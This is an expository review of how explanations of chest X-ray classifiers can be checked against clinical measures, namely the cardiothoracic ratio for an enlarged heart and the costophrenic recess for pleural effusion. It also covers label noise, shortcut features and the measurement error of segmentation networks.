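# Checking explanations of chest X-ray classifiers against clinical measurements of heart size and pleural fluid

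## Heart size, pleural fluid and the models that read them from X-rays

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes an X-ray image and gives each finding on a fixed list a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is. Two common findings on the list are cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The output doesn't include the reasons for each score. Explanation methods try to show what in the X-ray a score depended on, usually with a picture, but the picture can look convincing to a doctor even when it misrepresents how the network produced the score.

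Pictures that explain a classifier's decision can be checked against measurements that clinicians already use. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) takes up more of the width of the chest, and pleural fluid blunts a corner at the base of the lung. If an explanation method redraws a patient's X-ray so that the classifier no longer finds cardiomegaly, the heart should be narrower in the new picture, and a computer can measure this. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) proposed this kind of test for both conditions in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* and tried it on a classifier they had trained themselves.

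### The two diseases on a frontal X-ray

In a frontal chest X-ray, the beam passes through the chest from front to back or back to front. The lungs are full of air, so they block little of the beam and appear dark. Bone, heart muscle and fluid block more of it and appear pale. The heart therefore appears as a pale shape between two dark lungs, each ending below at the dome of the diaphragm. At the outer side, where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, the lung narrows to a sharp corner called the costophrenic recess.

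The usual sign of cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart, is a cardiothoracic ratio above one half. Radiologists calculate this ratio by dividing the heart's greatest width by that of the chest. *HeartSpot* (2022) notes that an enlarged heart can indicate an underlying or life-threatening heart problem. In a standing patient, the fluid of a pleural effusion sinks into the costophrenic recess, low in the chest, and blunts its angle. A larger amount forms a pale area with a curved upper edge, called the meniscus.

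The direction of the X-ray beam affects readings of both heart size and pleural fluid. The beam enters through the back in a posteroanterior (PA) view and through the front in an anteroposterior (AP) view, which is common for patients too ill to stand. The heart looks larger in an AP view because it is farther from the detector. Radiologists measure the cardiothoracic ratio on a PA film, according to *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) gave a radiology resident X-rays without naming the view. He commented on one X-ray that the diagnosis depended heavily on whether it was AP or PA, and that an effusion would be hard to exclude on AP.

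### Labels taken from reports

Training a classifier requires many correctly labeled X-rays, and having experts read every image would cost too much. MIMIC-CXR, a collection that is still widely used, instead takes its labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time of each examination. Software converts each report into labels for 14 categories, including cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 377,110 images from 227,827 examinations of emergency patients at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016.

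The main tool for this, the CheXpert labeler, follows hand-written rules in three steps. It searches the report for phrases that name a finding, including synonyms and abbreviations. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain from the words around it. Then it merges all mentions of a finding into one label. In one sample report, the radiologist called the heart size "top normal" and wrote, "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion." The labeler marked cardiomegaly as negative and effusion as positive rather than uncertain, despite the "if any".

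Most reports don't mention a given finding. About 17% of the examinations have a positive label for cardiomegaly and 7% have a negative one, while roughly seven in ten have no label. Researchers handle uncertain and missing labels differently. Singla and colleagues counted uncertain mentions as positive. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) treated uncertain and unmentioned findings as unlabelled in part of its training data.

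Johnson and colleagues checked the labels against 687 reports that a radiologist had labelled by hand. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of the software's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds; a perfect score is 1. For detecting any mention of the condition, F1 was 0.97 for effusion and 0.86 for cardiomegaly. For recognising that a report ruled the condition out, it was 0.94 and 0.78. Recognising uncertainty was much harder. The radiologist marked 14 reports as uncertain about cardiomegaly, and the CheXpert labeler identified none of them; the radiologist also disagreed with any "uncertain" label it did assign. Fourteen reports is a small sample, but a rule that turns "uncertain" into "positive" will carry such errors into the training data for cardiomegaly. The effusion labels look considerably more reliable than the cardiomegaly labels.

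A label can also match the report but not the image. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of radiologists read the images from 1,000 examinations while another read the reports. In 239 cases only the image readers found an abnormality, and in another 194 only the report readers did. Simple mistakes explain only a few of these disagreements. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) points to another cause, the patient's clinical history, which appears in the report and influences the person labelling from it. A classifier trained on such labels partly learns to predict what a radiologist who knew the patient's history would write, so training will favour anything visible in the image that correlates with that history.

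### What the score means

Singla and colleagues trained their classifier, a standard image network called DenseNet-121, on about 198,000 frontal X-rays from 51,000 patients, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its output for a finding, the classifier score, moves towards 1 on images with a positive label and towards 0 on the others. On 50,000 images from 12,000 other patients, the network reached an AUC of 0.87 for cardiomegaly and 0.95 for pleural effusion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

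AUC measures whether the scores come in the right order, not whether a score of 0.9 means a nine in ten chance of being positive. A classifier is calibrated if, among all images with a score of *p*, a fraction *p* are positive. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images and text, by attaching simple classifiers to its image layers and training them on PadChest, a large Spanish collection. For cardiomegaly, the final classifier reached an AUC of 0.905 but was still overconfident. The score has the form of a probability, but it seems best to check its calibration before relying on its value, and to remember that "positive" means a positive label. Tests of explanations mostly don't need calibration, only a score that moves clearly from one side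 of the scale to the other, so Singla and colleagues took their test images from the two ends, below 0.2 and above 0.8.

### One patient, two kinds of explanation

Singla and colleagues show an X-ray that their classifier scores as positive for pleural effusion. A doctor might reasonably ask what in the image led to that score.

The most common way to explain a classifier's score is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the X-ray that colours the regions said to matter most. Some methods compute it from the gradient, which is how much the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Others cover or blur parts of the image and record how the score changes. For a patient with pleural fluid, a sensible map would colour the base of the lung. This shows the doctor where to look, but not what the classifier responded to there, which could be the curved edge of the fluid, the general paleness,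 or a tube in the same place. Different diseases can also affect the same regions, so maps for two diagnoses can look much alike. Singla and colleagues give an example with cardiomegaly and effusion.

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change in this X-ray for the classifier to decide otherwise. It is a copy of the patient's own X-ray, altered as little as possible, that the classifier scores as negative. In this patient's copy, the meniscus is gone. Subtracting one image from the other gives a difference map, and here the differences are mostly in the lower lung, where a radiologist would look for an effusion. The pair of images therefore shows both what changed and where. Researchers can also measure the width of the heart and the shape of the recess in both images, which they can't do with a heat map.

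The second X-ray is an artificial image generated by another neural network, the explainer. It shows a change that would alter the classifier's decision, but the patient's X-ray might not change in that way with recovery.

### When a bad-looking explanation is correct

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, define an explanation's plausibility as how well it agrees with what its users already know about the task, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true decision process. Doctors can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but Jin and colleagues argue that they cannot judge faithfulness that way because nobody knows the model's internal process beforehand. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model, such as erasing the features that the explanation marks and checking whether the output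 changes.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, draws the same distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which it calls "fidelity". In its hypothetical example, a heat map highlights patient information printed in the background of a scan. The map would score badly on plausibility, but it could correctly explain a flawed classifier that uses that text to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

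Sourget and colleagues trained classifiers on PadChest and explained them with SHAP, which divides the image into patches and covers them up to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. For a patient with a pacemaker, the map for cardiomegaly marked the device as well as the heart. The map may well be accurate about the classifier, though it looks wrong to a doctor because a pacemaker is no evidence of heart size. People with heart disease get pacemakers, so the device and the label often occur together in the data, and a classifier can use the device to predict the label. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also found pacemakers "closely tied" with cardiomegaly for both of the classifiers it examined.

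A feature like this, which predicts the label in the data but isn't a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. The standard example, which *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also uses, is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on drains will do well on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and worse on those who still need the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the AUC was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them.

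Shortcuts need not be objects. Sourget and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.77 for cardiomegaly and 0.72 for effusion. They also trained networks on X-rays in which a black rectangle hid the lungs, and these still scored at least 0.85 for effusion. When the radiology resident read images with the lungs removed, he found 2 of the 35 conditions that were present, neither of them in an image with the rectangle. The networks were probably using information that he would not use.

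The classifier of Singla and colleagues responded differently, at least to pacemakers. They took 300 X-rays that showed a pacemaker and that the classifier had labelled positive for cardiomegaly, painted the pacemaker out, and found that the score changed by 0.03 on average. The pacemaker may still have mattered for individual patients, but the small average change suggests that a heat map highlighting it would be inaccurate for this classifier. A similar heat map may be accurate for the classifier trained on PadChest. A doctor would find both maps equally implausible and could not tell from looking at them which was accurate.

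The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. A counterfactual image may show the heart shrinking as the classifier's decision changes from cardiomegaly to normal, or the recess sharpening as an effusion disappears. These markers move as a clinician would expect, which is a form of plausibility that a computer can measure on thousands of images. Singla and colleagues infer from this that the classifier uses clinically relevant information when it decides. But the explainer may have altered other things in the same image, and the classifier may have responded to those. It is therefore unclear what the expected change in the markers shows about the classifier.

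## Measuring the cardiothoracic ratio from a segmentation

Checking whether a heart is narrower in an altered X-ray than in the original requires measuring it in both. A radiologist can do this with an on-screen ruler, but a test of explanations may use thousands of images, so researchers usually use software. A neural network marks out the heart and the lungs, and a short calculation turns the marked areas into a cardiothoracic ratio. Errors in the marking carry over into the ratio, and they matter a good deal here because the changes of interest may be only a few pixels wide.

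### From X-ray to ratio

To work out the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR), radiologists usually measure the width of the heart in two parts, because it lies off centre, mostly to the patient's left. They draw a line down the middle of the spine, measure from it to the furthest point of the heart on each side, and add the two distances:

CTR = (R + L) / T

Here R and L are the distances from the midline to the right and left borders of the heart, and T is the greatest width of the chest between the inner edges of the ribs.

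Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection Using Deep Learning Approach*, describe a fairly typical automatic method. It starts with segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an organ. Pixels with a high enough probability form the segmentation mask, a map that assigns each pixel to an organ or to the background. Most work on the CTR uses a network called U-Net or a variant of it. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image step by step to capture the layout of the whole chest. The second half enlarges the result back to full size, and links between the halves carry over fine detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose. Chamveha and colleagues trained one network on 331 outlined hearts and another on 383 outlined pairs of lungs, after adding rotated, blurred and noisy copies.

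Raw masks tend to have holes and stray specks. The specks are the bigger problem because the software measures from the outermost pixels of each organ, so one wrong pixel near the armpit would make the chest measure too wide. Chamveha and colleagues first grow each mask slightly and shrink it again, which closes the holes. They then split the mask into connected pieces, keeping the two largest for the lungs and, for the heart, the one nearest the centre of the image, provided it is big enough. Gupte, Niljikar and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs*, cleaned their masks by shrinking them twice and growing them once. The difference was hard to see by eye, but it cut the average error in the ratio by 12.5%. Such small changes can matter because the ratio depends on only four pixels of the finished masks.

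Two of those pixels are the leftmost and rightmost points of the heart mask. If the midline is vertical, the horizontal distance between them equals R + L regardless of the midline's exact position, so the software doesn't need to find the spine. If the patient is leaning or has a curved spine, this distance can differ from the sum of the radiologist's two measurements. The other two pixels are the outermost points of the right and left lungs, and the distance between them is T. The CTR is the first distance divided by the second.

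The cardiothoracic ratio depends slightly on the height at which chest width is measured. In *Novel Indexes in the Assessment of Cardiac Enlargement Using Chest Radiography*, Matusik, Popiela and Matusik (2025) measured the width at the chest's widest point and at the levels of the right and left diaphragm in 54 patients. Depending on the height used, 16, 17 or 18 patients had a ratio above 0.5.

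Suppose an X-ray is 256 pixels wide, the size that Singla and colleagues used for their classifier. If the heart mask reaches 34 pixels to the right of the midline and 72 pixels to the left, the heart is 106 pixels wide. With a chest width of 200 pixels, the CTR is 106 / 200 = 0.53, a little above the usual limit of 0.50. Each additional pixel of heart width raises the CTR by 0.005, and each additional pixel of chest width lowers it by about half as much. The CTR would fall by 0.03, to exactly 0.50, if the heart were six pixels narrower, or three on each side if it shrank evenly.

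Hospital X-rays have a much higher resolution than 256 pixels a side. Those in *Validation of an Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation for Hemodialysis Patients* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured roughly 2,600 to 3,400 pixels a side, so each pixel of the smaller image covers ten to thirteen pixels of the original's width. At 256 pixels, an error of about a pixel is unavoidable, however good the network is.

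### How closely the software matches people

The simplest way to validate such a system is to show experts its measurements and ask whether they would use them. Chamveha and colleagues did this with 1,022 X-rays from two public collections, about half of them labelled positive for cardiomegaly. The experts accepted all the measurements on 782 images (76.5%) without adjustment. The rate was similar with and without cardiomegaly (78.4% and 74.8%), and the failures the paper illustrates come from bad heart masks. An acceptance rate is useful to a hospital that wants to save radiologists' time, but less so for judging a change of 0.03 in the ratio, because it doesn't show how far off the rejected values were or how much error the experts would accept.

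Gupte and colleagues measured the error directly. Radiologists drew boxes around the heart and chest in 2,623 X-rays, and the researchers kept some back to compare the network's ratio with the radiologists'. The mean absolute error (the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction) was 0.021 on 244 images from the same sources as the training data and 0.018 on 183 images from another hospital. An error of this size is about four pixels of heart width in the example above. A few images in each set had much larger errors.

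Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*, found nearly the same average error with a commercial product. They compared its measurements with those of two chest radiologists on 160 X-rays, chosen so that a quarter had clear lungs and the rest had one of three conditions. The mean absolute error was 0.019 overall, ranging from 0.013 for clear lungs to 0.025 for pleural effusion, where fluid can hide the edges the network has to find. The software's ratios were on average 0.007 higher than the radiologists', and about 95% of the differences lay between −0.046 and 0.061. So even when the average error is four pixels, the error in some patients can be ten or more.

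People also disagree with one another, so a network's disagreement with human readers should be compared with the disagreement between two of them. The largest study of this kind, *Cardiothoracic ratio measurement using artificial intelligence* (Saiviroonporn, Rodbangyang and colleagues, 2021), tested the network of Chamveha and colleagues on 7,517 X-rays from a Bangkok hospital, 5,000 of them normal and 2,517 with cardiomegaly. A medical scientist and a radiology resident independently measured every image. The coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the differences as a percentage of the average ratio, was 2.13% between the two people and 5.78% between the network and manual measurement. For 95% of images, the manual and automatic values differed by between −15% and +13%. Near a ratio of 0.5, a 15% difference is about 0.075, or 15 pixels in the example.

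The same data also show how a weak segmenter can look strong. The network's average ratios were almost identical to the manual ones (0.447 against 0.455 for normal hearts, 0.569 against 0.570 for enlarged ones) because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Its accuracy at sorting patients with a cut-off of 0.5 was 87.9%, close to the 89.3% for manual measurement, because most errors don't move a patient's ratio across the cut-off. R², a common measure of how well one set of values predicts another, was 0.79 for all the images but only 0.34 for the enlarged hearts alone, though the errors were about as large in both cases. For errors of a given size, R² is higher when the patients differ more from one another. Saiviroonporn and colleagues conclude that validation studies should report agreement instead, which seems clearly right for measuring small changes.

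In *A clinical evaluation study of cardiothoracic ratio measurement using artificial intelligence* (Saiviroonporn, Wonglaksanapimon and colleagues, 2022), the Bangkok group ran four better-trained networks on the same 7,517 images. The variation against manual measurement fell to between 1.9% and 2.7%, roughly the variation between two people measuring by hand. The group then paired two of the networks and let radiologists pick the better result for each patient. On 9,386 new X-rays, two radiologists both accepted a result without adjustment 77.8% of the time. The figures for single networks are more relevant here because an automatic test of explanations has no radiologist to choose between results.

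Chou and colleagues tested a network on X-rays of 413 patients who receive haemodialysis (treatment for kidney failure). Its ratios differed from those of two kidney specialists by 0.83 percentage points (0.0083) on average, while those of the nurse practitioners who normally do the measuring differed by 1.52 points. The comparison favoured the network, because most of its training images came from the same hospital's dialysis unit six months earlier and the same specialists had outlined them.

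*Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection* (Kufel, Paszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) may come closest to the conditions of an explanation test, because it used X-rays shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels and included AP views of bedridden patients. Its network gave significantly lower ratios than four human readers, who did not differ significantly among themselves. In some of the worst cases, the researchers found curved spines, asymmetric AP images and dense patches in the lungs.

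Kufel, Czogalik and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of Cardiothoracic Ratio on Chest X-rays Using Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 14 studies and pooled those with comparable results. For detecting cardiomegaly, the pooled AUC was 0.959. The pooled difference between automatic and reference ratios was close to zero, at −0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.08), but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled, as in the Bangkok averages. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, and the differences for two groups of patients from a single study were +0.66 and −0.81 standard deviations.

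An error of about 0.02 per image seems reasonable to expect from a decent segmenter on real X-rays. A change of 0.03 in one patient is therefore hard to tell from noise, but averaging over many patients reduces the error. Gupte and colleagues report a root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, of 0.031. If the errors in the original and the altered image were independent, the error in their difference would be √2 times as large, about 0.044. Averaging over 100 patients would divide this by ten, to 0.0044, which is less than one pixel. In practice the two images are nearly identical, so the network will probably make similar mistakes on both, and these will partly cancel in the subtraction.

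Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, such as a network always measuring the cardiothoracic ratio 0.02 too low. Subtracting one image's ratio from another's removes the error, but only if it is the same in both images.

### What the 0.5 threshold is worth

Matusik and colleagues trace the cardiothoracic ratio to a 1919 description by Danzer, who measured the chest halfway through inhalation. Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues (2021) call the usual cut-off of 0.5 arbitrary in *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, and tested it against magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the standard method for measuring heart volume.

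Simkus and colleagues studied 309 patients who had a PA chest X-ray and a heart MRI within a month of each other. The ratio correlated only weakly with the MRI measurements. The strongest correlation, 0.41, was with total heart volume adjusted for body size. A cut-off of 0.51 identified 79 of the 148 patients with an enlarged left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, and correctly ruled out enlargement in 125 of the 161 without one. The AUC was only between 0.6 and 0.7 across the measures of enlargement. A ratio above 0.55 usually meant an enlarged heart and one below 0.45 a normal one, but the researchers advise against basing decisions on ratios in between. The ratio of 0.53 in the pixel example is in this middle range, and would still be with six fewer pixels.

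Nearly all of these patients came to a specialist heart hospital with something wrong, so the figures may not carry over to an emergency department. Other comparisons have given quite different results. Simkus and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of six studies, with echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart) as the reference, in which the ratio detected 83% of enlarged left ventricles. Only 45% of patients with a normal ventricle had a normal ratio, and this fell to 25% without the one study of children. Matusik and colleagues found the reverse in their 54 patients, with very few false alarms but many misses. Only 16 had a ratio above 0.5, while MRI showed an abnormally heavy left ventricle in 39. They suggest that the disagreement may be due to the definition of enlargement, the choice of MRI or ultrasound, and the size of the groups.

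The cardiothoracic ratio is limited partly because it reduces a three-dimensional organ to one width. An enlarged left ventricle can rotate the heart, hiding the extra volume on a frontal view. The right ventricle lies behind the breastbone and reaches the left border of the heart only when it is severely enlarged.

Other influences have nothing to do with the heart:

- **The X-ray view.** Kufel, Paszkiewicz and colleagues, who measured AP as well as PA images, set the limit at 0.55 for patients who were standing and 0.58 for those lying down.
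- **Breathing.** After a shallow breath the diaphragm stays high, so the heart lies flatter and looks wider in a smaller chest.
- **Body build and age.** Chests change shape with age in a way that raises the ratio. Matusik and colleagues cite a study of 110 elderly women in whom it rose by 2% over nine years. People with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease have larger lungs and lower ratios. *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter* quotes older publications that put the upper limit of normal at 0.55 for Black and Asian patients, and as high as 0.60 for newborns and the elderly.

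The cardiothoracic ratio can be a poor guide to the volume of the heart's chambers, so a doctor who wants to know the heart's true size should be wary of it. This limitation may matter less when testing explanations, because the classifier learned from labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and those radiologists were looking at the outline of the heart on an X-ray. The width of that outline may be a good marker of what they meant by cardiomegaly.

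The ratio also often disagrees with the labels. Chamveha and colleagues compared the two on the X-rays whose measurements their experts had accepted. In CheXpert, a large public collection, 42 of 172 images labelled positive for cardiomegaly (24%) had a ratio below 0.5, and 75 of 185 labelled negative (41%) had a ratio of 0.5 or more. In the other collection, the corresponding figures were 9% and 19%. Chamveha and colleagues attributed much of the mismatch to mild cases missed in the labelling. AP views, which both collections contain, may account for some of the rest. A classifier that had learned these labels perfectly would therefore often disagree with the 0.5 rule.

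It therefore seems better to measure the change in a patient's ratio than to count how many patients cross 0.5. Age and build don't affect a comparison between an X-ray and an altered copy of it, because they are the same in both. The size of the change can also be judged against the gap between normal and enlarged hearts. In the Bangkok data, the average manually measured ratio was 0.455 for normal hearts and 0.570 for enlarged ones, a gap of 0.115, or 23 pixels in a chest 200 pixels wide. A fall of 0.03 is about a quarter of that gap.

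The depth of the breath may change in a generated image. A generator could leave the heart at 106 pixels and widen the chest from 200 to 212, and the ratio would fall from 0.53 to 0.50 even though the heart had not changed. Anyone who reports a change in the ratio should also give the heart and chest widths separately.

### Checking the segmenter on generated images

All the validation studies above used real X-rays, and good results on those don't guarantee good results on counterfactual images, which a neural network generates. Segmenters already become less accurate when one set of real images differs from another. Chou and colleagues compared their network with one based on pix2pix, which had the best score on a standard public collection but did worse than Chou's network on the dialysis patients.

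The failures in the 2021 Bangkok study are more worrying for this use. The network failed outright on 299 images, 290 of which were normal. It failed on almost 6% of the normal X-rays, compared with 0.4% of those with cardiomegaly. Most of the failures involved narrow hearts, and Saiviroonporn and colleagues suspect that the training images contained too few of them. If an explainer turned X-rays with cardiomegaly into normal ones by shrinking the heart, the failures would be mostly among the edited images. Dropping the failed images would then remove the narrowest hearts and make the average change look smaller than it was.

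Generated images can introduce measurement errors. Suppose the generator blurs the edge of the heart slightly, and the segmenter therefore places the border one pixel further in on each side. The ratio falls by 0.01 though the heart is the same size. Neither subtraction nor averaging would remove this error, because it would occur in every generated image and in none of the originals. Segmentation can also hide a generator's error, since a network trained only on ordinary chests may outline an ordinary heart where the image shows a smudge. If the explainer was trained with feedback from a segmentation network, it may have learned to produce whatever that network marks as a heart, so the measurement should use a different network.

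The most direct check is to measure a sample by hand. The sample should include original images and images altered towards cardiomegaly and towards normal. At least two readers should measure them in random order, without knowing which images are generated or seeing the software's measurements. Having each reader repeat the measurements after a few weeks, as Kim and colleagues did after a month, would show how much a single reader varies. Readers should also be allowed to report that they can't find the border. In the 2022 Bangkok study, radiologists could not measure 369 of 9,755 real X-rays, and a much higher share among generated ones would itself be a result.

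The comparison is biased if the software's average error differs between real and generated images. For example, if the software underestimates the ratio by 0.01 on the originals and by 0.03 on the altered copies, then 0.02 of any measured fall is an artefact. That would be two thirds of a measured fall of 0.03.

The sample has to be large enough to detect an error of that size. The limits that Kim and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.027 for the difference between software and radiologists. If the spread is similar in real and generated images, 100 of each, all from different patients, would be enough to estimate the gap between the two average errors to within about 0.0075, or one and a half pixels. That would show whether most of a 0.03 change is real. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed only 23 images for their purpose, but they allowed differences of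 up to 0.15, or 30 pixels.

A second segmenter can measure every image with little extra work, whereas manual measurement covers only a sample. It should differ from the first in design and, more importantly, in training data. The researchers can then compare the changes in ratio that the two segmenters measure within each pair of images. The absolute ratios matter less, because two sound segmenters can have different constant errors. In the 2022 study by Saiviroonporn and colleagues, for example, one network tended to draw the heart too small and another the lungs too small, so their average ratios on the same 7,517 X-rays were 0.489 and 0.502.

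Those two networks would still be a poor pair for this check, because they learned from the same few hundred outlined images and could share any resulting weakness. Two segmenters may even agree on a change that isn't there, if blur moves the border inwards for both, and only the manual sample would reveal the error. Where they disagree about whether a heart grew or shrank, a person should measure that pair of images by hand.

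## Scoring the costophrenic recess

Pleural effusion has no ready-made measurement like the cardiothoracic ratio. Radiologists mostly judge by eye whether the costophrenic recess is still a sharp corner. Testing explanations requires a number, so some researchers measure the angle of the corner, while Singla and colleagues trained a network to recognise a healthy one. Neither number can be a better sign of effusion than the shape of the corner.

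### How much fluid blunts the corner

On a frontal X-ray, healthy recesses are acute angles that come "sharp to a point", according to the teaching website Radiology Masterclass. *AI-Assisted Pleural Effusion Volume Estimation from Contrast-Enhanced CT Images* (2025) reports that a healthy pleural space contains about 2 to 4 ml of fluid on each side. According to the *Pleural effusion* entry in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, extra fluid first collects under the lung and then spills into the lowest part of the recess, at the back of the chest. The outer corner, which is visible on a frontal X-ray, becomes blunt only when the fluid rises slightly above the top of the diaphragm. A side view can therefore show an effusion that isn't visible on the frontal view.

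Estimates vary of how much pleural fluid is needed before it shows in the costophrenic recess. Learning Radiology's *Pleural Effusions* gives about 75 ml for the back of the recess and 200 to 300 ml for the outer corner. *Recognition of pleural effusion on supine radiographs* gives 175 to 525 ml for the outer corner on an upright PA film. Radiopaedia also puts the minimum at about 175 ml, but says that as much as 500 ml can be present without any apparent change on the frontal view. *Pleural fluid volume estimation* (1996) compared X-rays with CT scans taken within 24 hours. The meniscus became visible at about 50 ml on the side view and 200 ml on the frontal view, and it hid the diaphragm at about 500 ml.

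Radiopaedia's *Blunting of the costophrenic angle* gives 200 ml for the lateral (side) view, while the other sources give 50 to 75 ml. The outer corner is also called the lateral angle, so the 200 ml figure may come from confusing the angle with the view.

About 200 ml seems a reasonable working figure for the fluid needed to blunt the corner on the frontal view, though it varies widely between patients. That is 50 to 100 times the normal amount, so a sharp corner doesn't rule out an effusion, and some X-rays correctly labelled positive will have healthy-looking corners. The label comes from a report on the whole examination, and the radiologist may have seen the fluid on a side view that the classifier never received.

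These figures apply to upright patients. When a patient lies on their back, the fluid spreads behind the lung and causes a faint haze, with the blood vessels still visible through it, as *Silver lining* describes. Such films can hide large amounts of fluid, according to Radiopaedia. *Recognition of pleural effusion on supine radiographs* examined 40 supine patients, and its list of signs includes the haze and a lost diaphragm outline but not a blunted corner. Singla and colleagues used AP as well as PA images of hospital patients, so some of the patients were probably lying down, and the recess may be the wrong place to look for fluid in those patients.

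A blunt corner can have causes other than fluid. Radiopaedia lists thickening of the pleura, scarring, collapsed lung tissue and emphysema. Radiology Masterclass explains that overexpanded lungs push the domes of the diaphragm down, which rounds off the corner. Even healthy people sometimes have a blunt corner. Radiopaedia cites a study that found blunt corners in 1.2% of 600 military recruits, and the radiologist Ben Felson attributed the blunting to old pleural disease.

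Both kinds of cause can mislead a test of explanations. If a patient has both a scarred recess and an effusion, a good counterfactual image would remove the fluid and leave the corner blunt. The test would count this as a failure. An explainer could also sharpen a corner by drawing a more domed diaphragm, without removing any fluid.

### Measuring the angle

The costophrenic angle is defined by three points: the tip of the recess, a point on the diaphragm and a point on the lateral chest wall. If **d** is the line from the tip to the diaphragm point and **w** the line from the tip to the chest wall point, the angle θ between them follows from

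cos θ = (**d** · **w**) / (|**d**| |**w**|)

Suppose the chest wall point is 20 pixels straight above the tip, and the diaphragm point is 20 pixels towards the middle of the chest and 15 pixels up. The product **d** · **w** is 20 × 0 + 15 × 20 = 300, and the lines are 25 and 20 pixels long. The cosine is therefore 300 / 500 = 0.6, which gives an angle of about 53°. If fluid flattens the lower edge, so that the diaphragm point is 24 pixels in and 7 pixels up, the cosine falls to 0.28 and the angle widens to about 74°.

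Software has measured costophrenic angles for decades. In *Computerized Delineation and Analysis of Costophrenic Angles in Digital Chest Radiographs*, Armato and colleagues (1998) automatically segmented the lungs in 600 PA X-rays, placed a small window over the approximate position of each angle, and traced the angle inside it.

Singla and colleagues took their definition of the angle from a 2013 method by a group developing tuberculosis screening software. The method takes the lowest pixel of each lung mask as the tip, then traces ten consecutive pixels along the diaphragm and the chest wall and calculates the angle from them. The position and the angle were accurate in 91% of 250 normal X-rays, 88% of 200 with blunting alone, and 92% of 200 with blunting and other abnormalities.

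Even when measured accurately, the angle does not reliably separate healthy corners from blunt ones. It averaged 71.6° in the normal group and 87.5° and 87.7° in the two blunted groups, with standard deviations between 23° and 26°. If the angles follow bell curves, a randomly chosen X-ray from the group with blunting alone would have a wider angle than a randomly chosen normal one only about 68% of the time. The true separation may be better, because some of these patients had only one blunt corner and the averages may include the healthy one.

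The angle is also sensitive to small errors in the outline. If one arm is ten pixels long, moving its end sideways by one pixel rotates the arm by almost 6°, more than a third of the gap between the group averages. This is a particular problem for counterfactual images of 256 by 256 pixels, where the recess occupies a small patch.

In 2016 the same group published a method that uses more than the angle. It finds the recess from the outline of the chest wall as well as the lung mask, and describes the brightness and shape of the surrounding region. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies each side of the chest. On 638 X-rays the AUC was 0.84 for the left side and 0.90 for the right, significantly better than with lung segmentation and the angle alone. Newer networks have higher AUCs, although on different images. *Deep learning model for pleural effusion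 detection via active learning and pseudo-labeling* reports an AUC of 0.97 for its own model and 0.96 to 0.98 for three commercial products.

The angle seems to be a rather weak detector of effusion, but it has an advantage for testing explanations because it has a unit and a clear meaning. If it falls by 20°, the corner has become sharper, and anyone can check this with a protractor.

### A detector's confidence as the score

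Singla and colleagues decided against the angle because an expert has to mark the three points, and software that learns to place them is prone to error. Drawing a box around the recess is much easier. They built their measure as follows:

1. They searched the radiology reports for two phrases, "lungs are clear" for healthy recesses and "blunting of the costophrenic angle" for blunt ones.
2. They took 300 X-rays for each class and drew boxes around the recesses by hand.
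3. They trained an object detector on these boxes. It builds on VGG-16, an image network that had already learned from MIMIC-CXR.

They call the detector Fast R-CNN, although the paper they cite introduced its successor, Faster R-CNN. Both examine many candidate boxes in an image and give each a confidence, from 0 to 1, that it contains the object. The recess score (SCP) is the detector's confidence that a box contains a healthy recess, so it should be high for a sharp corner and low for a blunt one.

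The recess detector wasn't used to train the explainer, so the explainer can't have learned to produce images that suit it. The segmentation network used to calculate the cardiothoracic ratio lacks this advantage because it was also used in that training.

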